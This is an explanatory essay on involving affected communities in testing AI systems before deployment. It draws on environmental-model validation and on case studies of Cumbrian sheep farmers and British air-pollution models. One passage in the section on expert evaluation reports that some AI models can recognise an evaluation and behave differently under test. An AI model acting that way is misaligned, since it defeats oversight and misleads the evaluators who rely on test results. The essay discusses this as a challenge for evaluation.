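# Involving affected communities in testing AI systems before deployment

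## What participatory validation is and where it came from

In participatory validation, people with direct experience of what a model or AI system represents or affects check its outputs, assumptions or behaviour. A modeller might ask farmers whether a simulated irrigation scheme behaves like their own. A welfare agency might ask people who have claimed benefits to test a chatbot before it starts advising claimants. The case for testing AI systems this way before release depends heavily on whether affected people find failures that experts miss.

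"Affected people" are those whose lives the system's outputs will change, whether or not they use it themselves. For example, a tenant may never see the software that a landlord uses to score applicants. "Before release" refers to pre-deployment review, meaning testing that can still change or stop a system before anyone uses it on people. Many people also find faults in AI systems after launch, when those faults harm them, but that is outside the scope here.

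By the late 1990s, environmental modellers were asking local people to check their simulations, partly because the usual way of testing a model had a weakness.

### How modellers check a model against data

An environmental model is typically a computer program that simulates how a landscape, river basin or ecosystem changes over time. In an agent-based model, each simulated farmer (an "agent") holds some plots and follows rules, such as planting the most profitable crop or giving up the farm at 65 if no heir wants it. The program applies these rules year after year and maps the result.

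A model's structure is the set of rules and relationships inside the program. A scenario is the set of outside conditions under which modellers run it, such as future crop prices. One structure run under five scenarios gives five maps, and a map can look wrong because the rules are wrong or because the assumed prices are. In *Participatory evaluation of agent-based land-use models*, Millington, Demeritt and Romero-Calcerrada (2011) found that some local people who reviewed a model of land use near Madrid confused the model's structure with its scenarios.

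*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) distinguishes verification, calibration and validation. Verification checks whether the program correctly carries out its makers' ideas, and much of it is debugging. Calibration adjusts the model's parameters until its output agrees with a set of observations. Validation shows that the model is accurate enough for its intended use, by criteria the modellers state in advance, and usually includes comparing simulated with observed data. A valid model in this sense need not be true, or even the best available. It is valid only in the context in which it was tested, so it needs to be validated again if the context changes.

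Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that a good match with the data does not prove a model right. They give the example of someone who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the writer at home cannot conclude that it is raining, because the writer may have stayed in for some other reason. It is the same mistake to conclude that a model is right because its output matches the data, as a correct model's would. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that something is wrong, although it may not show what.

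Holding back some of the data to test a model helps less than it seems to. Some hydrologists calibrate a model on one part of their records and then test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fits the rest poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes more calibration. Two wrong assumptions can also cancel out and make a faulty model look sound.

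An invented valley makes the difficulty concrete. It had 100 farms in 2000 and 60 in 2020, having lost two every year. Over the same period the crop price fell each year by 1% of its 2000 level, and each year two farmers retired without an heir. Consider two models:

- Model A: farms lost in a year = 2 × that year's fall in price (in percent of the 2000 price).
- Model B: farms lost in a year = the number of farmers who retire without an heir.

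After *t* years both models give 100 − 2*t* farms, which is exactly what happened. Now suppose the government guarantees the crop price from 2020 onwards. In Model A the yearly fall is zero, so the losses stop and the valley still has 60 farms in 2040. Model B doesn't include prices, so if retirements continue at the old rate, it leaves 20. The guarantee looks like a success in Model A and a waste of money in Model B. Nobody can use the historical record to choose between them, because prices and retirements moved in step throughout. A farmer who watched the neighbours leave might well know which model is closer to the truth.

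Different model structures can give the same output, which modellers call equifinality. The word comes from systems theory and from the study of landforms, where similar hills can result from quite different histories. Beven (2005) argues in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that this is normal in hydrology. Models tend to have more adjustable numbers than the available measurements can determine, and adding processes for realism usually adds more of them. Modellers can avoid noticing the problem by searching for the single best fit and ignoring the many others that are nearly as good. These fits can differ substantially. Khatami compared the internal water flows of hydrological models and found different patterns even among models with almost the same error.

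Oreskes and colleagues concluded that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, and they thought the same was true of many artificial intelligence models. Rykiel thinks that people validate models all the time. They disagree largely about what "validate" means, since Rykiel accepts that a match with data cannot establish a model's scientific content and claims only that it can establish fitness for a purpose. Participatory validation only needs to establish this fitness. Even so, twenty years of perfect fit would not justify using either model to judge the valley's price guarantee, because the guarantee changes the context.

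### Asking people as well as data

If matching the map cannot show that the rules are right, one option is to ask people who know how the decisions get made. Millington had already done this as a doctoral student. The blog post *Stakeholder Participation and Expertise* explains that equifinality, where different rules can produce the same result, calls for some further way of judging a model, and that local people are probably the main source of knowledge about how local people decide. They may also notice omissions that experts miss. The standard example is from Cumbria, where British government scientists neglected sheep farmers' knowledge of their own hills after the Chernobyl disaster.

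Testimony of this sort can help modellers choose between models that fit the data equally well. It can also be wrong, since a farmer may misjudge why the neighbours sold up. When a farmer finds a map realistic, that is just one more match, like a match with the data, and both models of the invented valley would have produced it. A specific objection ("nobody here sold because of prices") is much more informative than approval. This matters for AI, where a developer may be tempted to report that a community panel was satisfied.

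The lightest form of participatory validation is to show people the model's output maps and ask whether they look plausible. The equivalent for an AI system is to show affected people a sample of its answers or decisions and ask which ones are wrong or harmful.

Modellers can also explain the assumptions and ask participants what is false or missing. This works only partly for AI, because a land-use model has rules that someone can read out in an interview, whereas a large language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. People can still question choices such as what information the system receives, which requests it should refuse, and how its makers define a term like "abuse". *Reality Check*, a position paper on AI evaluation by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), recommends engaging outside stakeholders partly to reveal such assumptions.

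A more demanding method is to have people play the model's agents. Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001), in *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems*, turned a simulation of irrigated rice farming in the Senegal River valley into a game. Players drew cards that set their goals and social status, then sought credit and decided when to water their plots. Over five half-day sessions, local participants found the game's representation of their irrigation schemes satisfactory. However, no session got past the second cropping season, so the sessions were too short to test how the model behaved over time.

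Ten players from different parts of the valley attended a three-day workshop in October 1999. They objected more, mainly to the weight the model gave to social status. Two local observers suspected that the players, who had never met before, were mostly being politically correct, so their objections may not have revealed a fault in the model. The players also tended to choose the roles of hard-working farmers who repay their loans, which left some situations unexplored. Any study that counts the failures people report needs an independent way to decide which reports are right.

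The closest counterparts in AI are field testing, in which people use a system under realistic conditions, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly. Evaluators sometimes simulate the user with software, but a person who has actually had a benefit claim refused, for example, can take that role instead.

Finally, people can help build the model from the start, as they do in a movement called "companion modelling". *Agent-Based Participatory Simulations* (Guyot and Honiden, 2006) describes the combination of games and simulations as one of the movement's foundations. *Modeling with Stakeholders for Transformative Change* (van Bruggen, Nikolic and Kwakkel, 2019) lists companion modelling among the four most prominent approaches to modelling with stakeholders, along with group model building. In AI, affected people would help choose the system's task, its data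 and the standard for a good answer. This may prevent failures that a later test would only detect, but it also makes detection harder to study, because people who helped design a system are no longer independent testers of it.

Most work in this tradition was not designed to count errors. In *Modelling with stakeholders*, Voinov and Bousquet (2010) complain that stakeholders often get no more than lip service. When participation works, they write, people understand the system better and see more clearly what a proposed solution would do. Both benefits are useful, but a project can achieve them without recording whether stakeholders found a fault that the modellers had missed.

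### Three motives for participation

*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) distinguishes normative, instrumental and substantive reasons for involving the public. Suppose a welfare agency invites twenty claimants to test its chatbot. If its motive is normative, it thinks people ought to have a say in a system that will affect them, and it should judge the session by whether the process was open and fair. If its motive is instrumental, it has already decided to launch and wants claimants to trust the result. If its motive is substantive, it expects claimants to know something that will lead to a better outcome.

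The question about missed failures concerns only part of the substantive motive. For Stirling, better outcomes include technologies that serve widely shared public values, so claimants might reasonably say that the agency should hire more staff and drop the chatbot. Millington and colleagues use "substantive" more narrowly, for the hope that other people know things the scientist has not considered, and detecting missed failures fits this narrower sense.

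The motives are worth keeping apart because evidence for one is not evidence for another. The normative argument for inviting claimants would still hold even if they found nothing that experts miss, and an agency might ignore whatever they did find. Using people's participation to legitimise a decision that their views could not change is called co-optation, and a workshop run for that purpose may look much like any other from the outside. *"Opening up" and "closing down"* argues that technical appraisal can be used to justify a choice just as easily as public participation can.

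### Expert evaluation of AI in 2026

Affected people have to improve on expert evaluation to find failures that experts miss. Expert evaluation is testing by people chosen for their technical or professional training and by the automated tools they use.

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score a system and compare it with others. Many benchmarks use single questions with short or multiple-choice answers, while others simulate longer conversations. Because nobody can read millions of outputs, evaluators often have one language model grade another's answers, as Schwartz and colleagues describe. Oreskes and colleagues recommended the term "bench-marking" for a related practice in the earth sciences because it suggests comparison with an accepted standard without implying that the standard is true.

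Developers also run their own safety tests. Anthropic ran a standard set on Claude Mythos 5.1, covering requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also reported on child safety for Claude Opus 5. So experts do find failures, including in areas where a parent or a person in distress might seem better placed to spot them.

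Developers can use automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, both in testing and after release. In Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, classifiers detect requests related to hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic had red-teamers from inside and outside the company try to get around these safeguards. Professional red-teamers like these are skilled at attacking systems, but they may have no experience of the situations in which ordinary users will rely on those systems.

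Schwartz and colleagues criticise benchmarks in particular for involving stakeholders too little and missing cultural nuance, and warn that some failures appear only in a particular setting or after prolonged use. This is a plausible account of where affected people might help, but it concerns the limits of one method and does not compare what two groups of testers found.

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A system that behaves well only under test can therefore earn the same score as one that behaves well everywhere. Affected people may produce more realistic conversations than a benchmark does, which could make a test harder to recognise, but a model may still be able to recognise a session in which people are looking for faults.

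## Theory: why affected people might find failures that experts miss

Claimants who test a welfare agency's chatbot usually know less than its developers about how it works. If they find failures that the developers' experts miss, they must know something relevant that the experts don't, or look in places the experts don't. Since the 1990s, scholars of science and policy have argued over what people without scientific training know that specialists don't, and which of those people know it. Their arguments imply fairly specific predictions about which failures affected people should catch, and a study can check those predictions by counting the failures they find.

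### The extended peer community

Scientists usually rely on other specialists to check their work. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) argue in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* that this is not enough when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". One of their examples is sea-level rise, where governments may have to plan the resettlement of coastal districts long before the forecasts are reliable. They call such problems "post-normal" and want an "extended peer community", made up of everyone with a stake in the problem, to help judge the quality of the science.

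They present it as the next step in a process already under way. Only fellow specialists can judge a report in pure research, but in applied research the users judge the product too, and they may care about different things from its makers. For example, a rare accident may matter less to a manufacturer than to a customer. Clients help judge the work of doctors and engineers without having their training, and people who live with the consequences of a policy would take part in much the same way.

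Funtowicz and Ravetz expect affected people to find errors because they are more alert to the symptoms of a problem and have more reason to care whether official reassurances are sound. They also know local conditions, which can determine which data are relevant. Local citizens, for example, were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of what turned out to be Lyme disease, a tick-borne disease that was then unknown. This example doesn't establish how often affected people notice a problem first, or how often they see a pattern that isn't there.

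In another of their examples, a regulator measures a toxic substance as an average over time or over a population. The average may be adequate for general purposes, but it can hide dangerous peaks and harm to unusually sensitive people. Similarly, a chatbot's average benchmark score could hide bad advice to a small group of claimants.

One objection is that affected people are biased by self-interest. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own, which they are less aware of. This is a good reason to listen to both groups, but it doesn't help decide which is right when they disagree. Funtowicz and Ravetz also worry about participants who ignore any evidence against their case, and they leave the problem of maintaining quality for the future. Thirteen years later, in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*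 (2006), Ravetz called the extended peer community an "essentially political idea" whose legitimacy still had to be established.

In *Participation and expert knowledge*, Yearley, Forrester and Bailey (2001) compared Funtowicz and Ravetz's idea with how members of the public responded to an air-quality model. They report that the responses were more varied than the idea would suggest. People considered whether the model was sound and useful, but also asked what else the money could have paid for and what political purpose the model was likely to serve.

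Claimants testing an agency's chatbot might object that its purpose is to discourage claims. They could be right, but this is not a failure an evaluator can reproduce. A study that counts failures should therefore record such objections separately. If it discards them, the agency can more easily present the session as the claimants' consent to the launch.

The published cases may also overstate how reliable local knowledge is. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that local knowledge has repeatedly proved more sensitive to local realities, and that researchers have come to favour such cases. If researchers prefer conflicts in which the experts turned out to be wrong, their cases cannot show how often local people are right.

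### Experience-based expertise

Collins and Evans (2002) accept that people without qualifications can have real expertise, but ask how far this extends. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* they reserve the term "experience-based experts" for people whose experience has given them special technical expertise that no certificate recognises. These people belong to small specialist groups and are not spread throughout the population. Experience alone isn't enough. Years of lying in bed in the morning, for example, don't make someone an expert at it, because anyone can do it without practice.

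The Cumbrian sheep farmers whom government scientists neglected after Chernobyl do qualify as specialists. They had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades and knew how rainwater behaved on the fells. Collins and Evans think the case involved two groups of specialists, one without formal credentials, whereas many people treat it as proof that the public has scientific expertise.

They use a thought experiment to separate expertise from having a stake. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep, but the farmers would still be the ones who understood them. The financiers would have a right to be heard in the political decision and could send a solicitor to speak for them, but a solicitor could not exercise the farmers' skill on their behalf.

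Someone claiming a benefit for the first time has a large stake in the agency's chatbot but may know little about the benefits system. A volunteer adviser who has helped with hundreds of claims has less at stake and probably knows more. On Collins and Evans's view, an agency that mainly wants to find failures should look for such advisers and for claimants with long experience. If the agency thinks claimants are entitled to a say, it has a reason to invite newcomers as well.

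Knowledge also has to reach the people who can use it. Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to contribute to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who work in it. The farmers could contribute but didn't speak the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn from them. They needed only one side to understand the other, or a translator who understood both. Medical researchers listened to AIDS activists in San Francisco only after the activists had learned the language of the science. In a chatbot test, someone may have to turn "it talked to me as if I was lying" into a conversation that engineers can reproduce. Without that help, the study will miss some of what claimants know.

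Collins and Evans sometimes want less public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask on television to show that its way of transporting the fuel was safe, and the flask survived. Other experts pointed out that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels. Rails could have pierced the flask, and wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

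That December, NASA and the US aviation regulator crashed an airliner carrying a fuel intended to reduce fires. As in the previous case, viewers could judge only what they saw. They saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. But the experts said the crash was more severe than planned, the fire was milder than it looked, and some passengers could have escaped.

Viewers nevertheless seem to have doubted the electricity board's assurances. Collins and Evans call this "discrimination", which means judging a claim by who is making it and whether it sounds self-serving. The Cumbrian farmers were better at this because they had dealt with the nuclear plant's managers for years. Affected people may similarly be good at spotting doubtful claims about an AI system, even when they can't test the system themselves.

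This limit is stricter for some technologies than for others. Collins and Evans think that users' experience is an essential part of the expertise on cars and personal computers, so the relevant group includes much of the public. A general-purpose chatbot resembles a personal computer in this respect, but software that scores tenants does not, because the tenants never operate it. The limit also applies to scientists, who have no special authority outside their own specialism. A machine-learning engineer is therefore no more expert than anyone else on how people read a letter from the benefits office.

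### Matias and Price's five stages

In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), Nathan Matias and Megan Price apply arguments of this kind to AI. Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate rights violations. They want people with lived experience to help design evaluations, collect the data and interpret the results. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* summarises the five areas in which they expect this to improve the science.

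They call the first "equipoise". People who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared scientific process and accept its outcome. For instance, an agency and a claimants' group could agree before a test which results would stop the chatbot's launch. This doesn't find failures by itself, but it makes it harder for the agency to ignore the failures testers find.

The second area, measurement, bears most directly on missed failures. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system to improve patients' health and judges it by the cost of their care. Costs are easy to track, but they also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, and a patient or nurse may notice this problem before an analyst does.

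Price describes a larger case in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*. For years the Chicago police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. After a judge ordered the release of the full complaints in 2020, a nonprofit newsroom, the Invisible Institute, organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise them. The police had summarised some incidents as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search, but the volunteers classed them as sexual assault or rape. The volunteers' labels were then used to train a machine-learning model to sort the remaining complaints.

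This is good evidence that who labels the data can change what a model learns, but weaker evidence about how affected people compare with experts. The police were not a neutral comparison group, because they had an interest in the milder labels, and the volunteers were correcting official summaries rather than the output of an AI system.

Third, affected people can help explain why a system produces the results it does by offering hypotheses, although they cannot inspect its workings. One case Matias and Price use is a field experiment on Reddit, in which participation in the research helped produce a theory of how readers' fact-checking changes what the site's algorithm recommends.

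The fourth area is inference, the step from data to conclusions. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Pennsylvania child-welfare staff used to identify families at high risk. They found that it was unfairly placing certain families in that category, and HRDAG credits public involvement with helping to correct for bias. However, this was the work of a mixed team that included statisticians and lawyers, and the tool was already in use, so it is unclear how much the families themselves would have found before launch.

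Finally, affected people can help interpret the results. An evaluator might report that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 2% of conversations. Claimants can say how missing a deadline would affect them, and whether they would have noticed the error in time.

According to Price, many scientists accept that participation is right but fear that it will degrade the science. The cases are a reasonable answer to that fear. Price's conclusion, "The data are clear", is too strong for the narrower question of whether affected people find failures that experts miss, because neither the Chicago case nor the Allegheny case compared affected people with an equally well-resourced team of experts on the same system.

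### What the theory predicts

None of these authors set out to forecast the results of an AI test, but their arguments imply some.

Affected people should be good at finding false assumptions about local conditions. For example, a chatbot might tell claimants to upload a form within seven days. An expert can check that instruction against the rules, but a claimant may know that the upload page rejects photographs from cheap phones and that the nearest scanner is in a library that opens twice a week.

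Affected people should also be good at finding problems that arise in real use. Expert testers tend to ask clear questions, whereas a frightened person may leave out the one fact that determines the answer. Schwartz and colleagues expect engagement with outside stakeholders to reveal unanticipated uses before deployment. But a claimant in a paid test session is not in the middle of a crisis, so the session will only partly reproduce real use.

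The third strength should be recognising what counts as harm. An answer can be accurate and still humiliate the person who receives it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members helped write the criteria for judging such images, drawing on knowledge from their own lives that reference pictures and automated methods alone could hardly capture. As a check that takes fewer resources, the paper suggests showing community members criteria written by a language model, and working with them more closely if their views differ greatly from those criteria. Affected people may therefore be most useful in setting the standard, which experts or software can then apply to thousands of outputs.

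Affected people should do poorly at finding failures that they can't see from their own case. A tenant who loses a flat because screening software gave them a low score sees only one rejection. Someone would have to compare many applicants to learn whether the software marks down everyone with a foreign surname. Affected people should also struggle to find failures that take technical access to detect, such as a flaw in the training data.

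Very rare failures are hard for any small group to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and 20 claimants hold ten conversations each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Software that runs 10,000 test conversations will almost certainly trigger the failure, but may not detect it.

Whom developers invite to test can matter more than how many people they invite if the failure is concentrated in one group. Suppose the dangerous advice goes only to people who care for a disabled relative, that these carers account for one conversation in 200, and that one in five of their conversations goes wrong. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but five carers holding ten conversations each would almost certainly find the failure.

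Studies could test these predictions. If claimants beat experts on hidden security flaws by as much as they do on local conditions, lived experience is probably not the reason, and they may just have spent longer testing. A study could also compare people with long experience of the benefits system with people who only have a stake in it. Collins and Evans's account implies that the first group should find more failures. If both groups did equally well, the broader extended peer community would look more useful for finding failures.

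### Counting what each group finds

Suppose a team of experts and a group of claimants test the same chatbot for the same number of hours, and an independent panel decides which of the reported failures are real. The experts find 40 valid failures and the claimants find 30, including 12 that both groups find.

| | Experts found it | Experts missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants found it | 12 | 18 |
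| Claimants missed it | 28 | unknown |

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures. The claimants' added findings are the 18 that the experts missed.

Evaluators can try to estimate the unknown number with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and then catch more. If 40% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. The experts found 12 of the 30 failures that the claimants found, which is also 40%. If the experts' 40 failures are 40% of the total, there are 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 failures, and neither group has found 42 of them.

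This works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that a failure the experts have found is no more and no less likely than any other to turn up on the claimants' list. The theory gives good reason to expect otherwise. Imagine that the chatbot really has 80 failures:

- Of 30 technical failures, the experts find 24, the claimants find 5, and 4 are on both lists.
- Of 50 failures that involve claimants' circumstances, the experts find 16, the claimants find 25, and 8 are on both lists.

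The totals are again 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still gives 100, which is 20 too many. When groups search in different places, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as the theory's predictions become more accurate.

The error can also go the other way, because some failures are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are 15 easy failures, of which the experts find 12 and the claimants 10, including 8 that both find. There are also 140 difficult failures, of which the experts find 28 and the claimants 20, including 4 that both find. The totals are the same again, but the chatbot now has 155 failures. No version of the calculation counts failures that neither group could find.

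The figure of 18 is also a misleading measure of the claimants' contribution, because almost any second group would have found something new. A fairer measure compares it with the number of new failures a second team of experts would find. Suppose this team also finds 40 failures, 28 of which the first team had already found. It adds 12, so the claimants' advantage is 18 − 12 = 6.

For two expert teams with similar training, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 28, or about 57 failures. That must be too low, since the first team and the claimants have already found 58 between them.

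The difference of six may still be luck, because another team of experts might have added 20. A convincing study would need several groups of experts and several of claimants, all with the same time, instructions and version of the system. It should also check how many of the second expert team's 12 failures are among the claimants' 18. If five are, the claimants add only 13 to what the two expert teams found together.

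False alarms also take up time that could have gone into more testing, because somebody has to check every report. If the claimants submitted 60 reports to produce their 30 valid failures, half of their reports were wrong or impossible to confirm, compared with only a fifth for the experts if they submitted 50 to produce 40.

However, the number of reports counted as false alarms depends on who sits on the panel. A panel of engineers might dismiss "it made me feel accused" as a matter of taste, while a panel of claimants might accept too many reports. If a mixed panel accepted six more of the claimants' reports, all describing new failures, the claimants would add 24 failures, and their advantage over the second expert team would double to 12. The panel should therefore judge reports without knowing who wrote them. It also needs rules for when two reports describe the same failure, since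 merging them changes the overlap.

Weighting failures by severity can reverse the result. Suppose three of the claimants' 18 added findings are serious, compared with six of the second expert team's 12. If a serious failure counts as much as ten minor ones, the claimants score 3 × 10 + 15 = 45 and the experts score 6 × 10 + 6 = 66. The weight of ten is disputable, and the people who would suffer the failure may well choose a different one from the people selling the system. Evaluators should publish the number of failures at each level of severity so readers can apply their own weights.

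## Case reports: residents and farmers who challenged environmental models

The best-known cases of local people correcting environmental scientists come from case reports, in which a researcher describes what happened in one place, often after taking part in it. Nobody counted failures in these cases. Three British reports, on radioactive fallout, air pollution and flooding, contain enough detail to work out who noticed each error and whether anybody confirmed it. On a close reading, local people deserve some credit, but less than they usually get.

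### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, but only for three weeks.

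Anne Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks seemed long enough. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and its concentration halves about every 12 days. A lamb that starts at 1,500 and eats clean grass drops below the limit after about a week and reaches roughly 450 after three. Even a lamb that started at 3,300 would be fit to sell by then.

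The sum is right, but it assumes that the grass is clean. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram loses only about 84 a day, so it will stay at 1,500 if it takes in the same amount from the grass. The ministry expected caesium to bind to the soil and very little to reach new grass. According to *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, this advice came from studies of lowland farm soils, which are high in clay and low in organic matter, and measurements on such soils did show the problem fading quickly. The fells have acid, peaty soils in which caesium stays mobile. Lambs there kept replacing the caesium they excreted, and on 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. In Rykiel's terms, the ministry applied a model that was valid for the lowlands to a context where nobody had tested it.

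Nisbet doesn't credit the farmers with finding this error, the most famous in the story. Scientists found it by taking measurements. Howard, Beresford and colleagues (1987) reported in *A comparison of caesium 137 and 134 activity in sheep* that contamination of upland vegetation had stayed higher than many people expected. The farmers knew the fells well, but they couldn't see caesium moving from peat into grass.

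The farmers did find an error about farming. The ministry told them to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell, but the official plan took no account of how hill farmers raise and sell lambs. They normally bring the lambs down from rough grazing to better pasture, fatten them for three weeks and then sell them. There isn't enough good grass to keep them any longer. Lambs that stay too long lose condition and fetch a lower price, and the breeding ewes may go hungry. When choosing the day to sell, a farmer has to weigh market prices, the state of the pasture, the build-up of disease and the condition of the ewes. For most hill farmers, this sale brings in the only significant income of the year.

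The farmers soon turned out to be right. On 18 August, the government responded to overgrazing by introducing a scheme called Mark and Release. Inspectors measured live sheep and painted those that were over the limit. Farmers could move or sell the painted sheep, although nobody could slaughter them until they passed a later test. But farmers had to give five days' notice of a sale and spend extra time gathering the flock, which worsened the animals' condition.

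Some of the farmers' other suspicions are harder to assess. Many reasonably wondered whether the caesium really came from the nuclear site at Sellafield, just below the fells, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Nobody had measured radioactivity on the fells before 1986, so scientists had no earlier readings for comparison. A study counting failures would have to record the question as unresolved.

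The Country Landowners Association argued that caesium would leave the soil only through erosion. In a written answer to the House of Lords, the government replied that this claim rested on an American study of alluvial silt loam, and that the conditions in that study were irrelevant to upland peat (Hansard, 1988). If the government was right, the landowners had repeated the ministry's mistake of two years earlier by relying on evidence from the wrong kind of soil.

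The ban initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90%, but the decline then almost stopped. The Independent reported that restrictions still applied to 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria after 26 years. The Food Standards Agency lifted them on 1 June 2012, after new surveys and a calculation that even people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive at most about 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year. The usual reference level is one millisievert a year.

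Farmers' local knowledge was more useful for rejecting bad remedies, and it did not bring that date forward. In 1997 radiation scientists asked farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to the restrictions, such as improving the upland pasture or dosing sheep with Prussian Blue, a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb. The farmers or the other groups rejected many of these, partly because they would damage the lamb's reputation as a natural product, and the restrictions stayed.

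Much of the case's fame is due to the sociologist Brian Wynne, who with colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* uses the farmers' experience to explain why people trust or distrust scientific advice. It was not meant to list the scientists' errors and who found each one, so it is unsurprising that later readers have treated the soil error and the farming error as one.

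### Air pollution in Sheffield, Bristol and York

British councils began using computer models of air pollution in the 1990s because they couldn't put a monitor on every street. The models combine readings from a few sites with traffic surveys, factory emissions and the weather. In 1997 and 1998 researchers showed maps from Sheffield's model to two groups of residents and one group each of traffic campaigners, small businesses, environmental societies and public health professionals. *Participatory Modelling and the Local Governance* (Yearley, Cinderby et al., 2003) describes their objections.

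The model assumed that factories emitted pollutants up to their legal limits. This would be cautious if factories obeyed the law, since they would usually emit less. But residents believed that factories often exceeded the limits, especially during cleaning and repairs, which they thought the licences did not cover. They cited what factory employees had told them.

They also objected to averaging emissions over a year. Suppose a factory is allowed to emit an average of 10 kilograms of a pollutant an hour. It emits 8 in a normal hour, but 200 in each of the 40 hours a year when it cleans its equipment. Its average is (8 × 8,720 + 200 × 40) / 8,760, or about 8.9, which is within the limit. A model that assumes a steady 10 will overstate the yearly total and still leave out the 40 hours in which the factory emits 20 times the assumed amount. Funtowicz and Ravetz saw the same problem in regulators'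 averages.

Participants raised a similar objection about traffic. The model used emissions from the average car and bus, but they argued that poorer areas had dirtier vehicles. If the vehicles on one street emit 50% more than average, the model will underestimate traffic pollution there by a third.

These are good objections because they are specific enough to check. An inspector could measure a factory's emissions on a cleaning day, and a surveyor could record the age of the cars on a poor estate. Yearley and colleagues thought that the comments often seemed well founded, and council officials took them seriously, but the researchers report no such checks, so the objections remain possible but unconfirmed failures. Some may also have come from the public health professionals, who were not really laypeople.

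The Sheffield researchers had not recorded which places people were talking about, which made the comments hard to compare with the model, so in the next study they asked people to draw maps. In Bristol they worked with three community associations and a group of cycling campaigners. Each group met twice, first to discuss air pollution and the council's modelling, and then to mark problem areas on a large map in any way they liked. Participants often included noise, smells and dust. The researchers digitised the maps and usually showed them to the participants for correction.

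The residents' maps largely matched the model, and the same places tended to come out worst in both. Yearley and colleagues treat this agreement as a reason to trust the residents, but it is a fairly weak one because almost anyone would expect the busiest roads to be the most polluted. The residents had also discussed the council's modelling before drawing their maps, so they may already have known which areas it identified.

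The maps disagreed on the western side of the city centre, where the cyclists reported more pollution than the model predicted. Yearley and colleagues suggest that the cyclists noticed the pollution because they spent time in standing traffic on a one-way system, or that something in the model had produced the difference. Both could be true. A person behind a bus breathes different air from a person on the pavement, and a model can be right about the average for a street but be a poor guide to what a cyclist breathes there. Nobody took readings to find out. The Bristol maps also arrived after the council had chosen its pollution zone, so they could not affect the choice.

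York's council went further and placed additional monitors where the residents' maps differed from the model's. This is a good test because each reading can count against one of the maps. Placing some monitors where the maps agree would make it even better, since they could both be wrong. But Yearley and colleagues do not report what York's monitors recorded, so the case does not show whether residents had found errors.

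In York, the residents' map reportedly became official policy. By law, the council had to declare an air-quality management area wherever nitrogen dioxide might exceed the national target in 2005. City of York Council's *Declaration of Air Quality Management Area(s)* (2001) shows that the council's own assessment had identified five such places. The council offered households three options. Map A covered only the five places, and Map B joined them along the busy roads. Map C was larger and combined the areas that residents had drawn in focus groups.

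The council sent leaflets to 6,187 households and received 681 replies. Of these, 64% chose Map C, 26% chose Map B and 7% chose Map A. The council described the result as accurate to within 3.5 percentage points, but this figure allows only for chance in a random sample, and people who cared about pollution were probably more likely to reply. About 436 households chose Map C, or 7% of those sent a leaflet. Businesses also preferred Map C, although only 49 of 1,000 replied. The tourism industry's representatives wanted one of the smaller zones. The environment department's *Local Authority Details* dates the zone from 21 January 2002.

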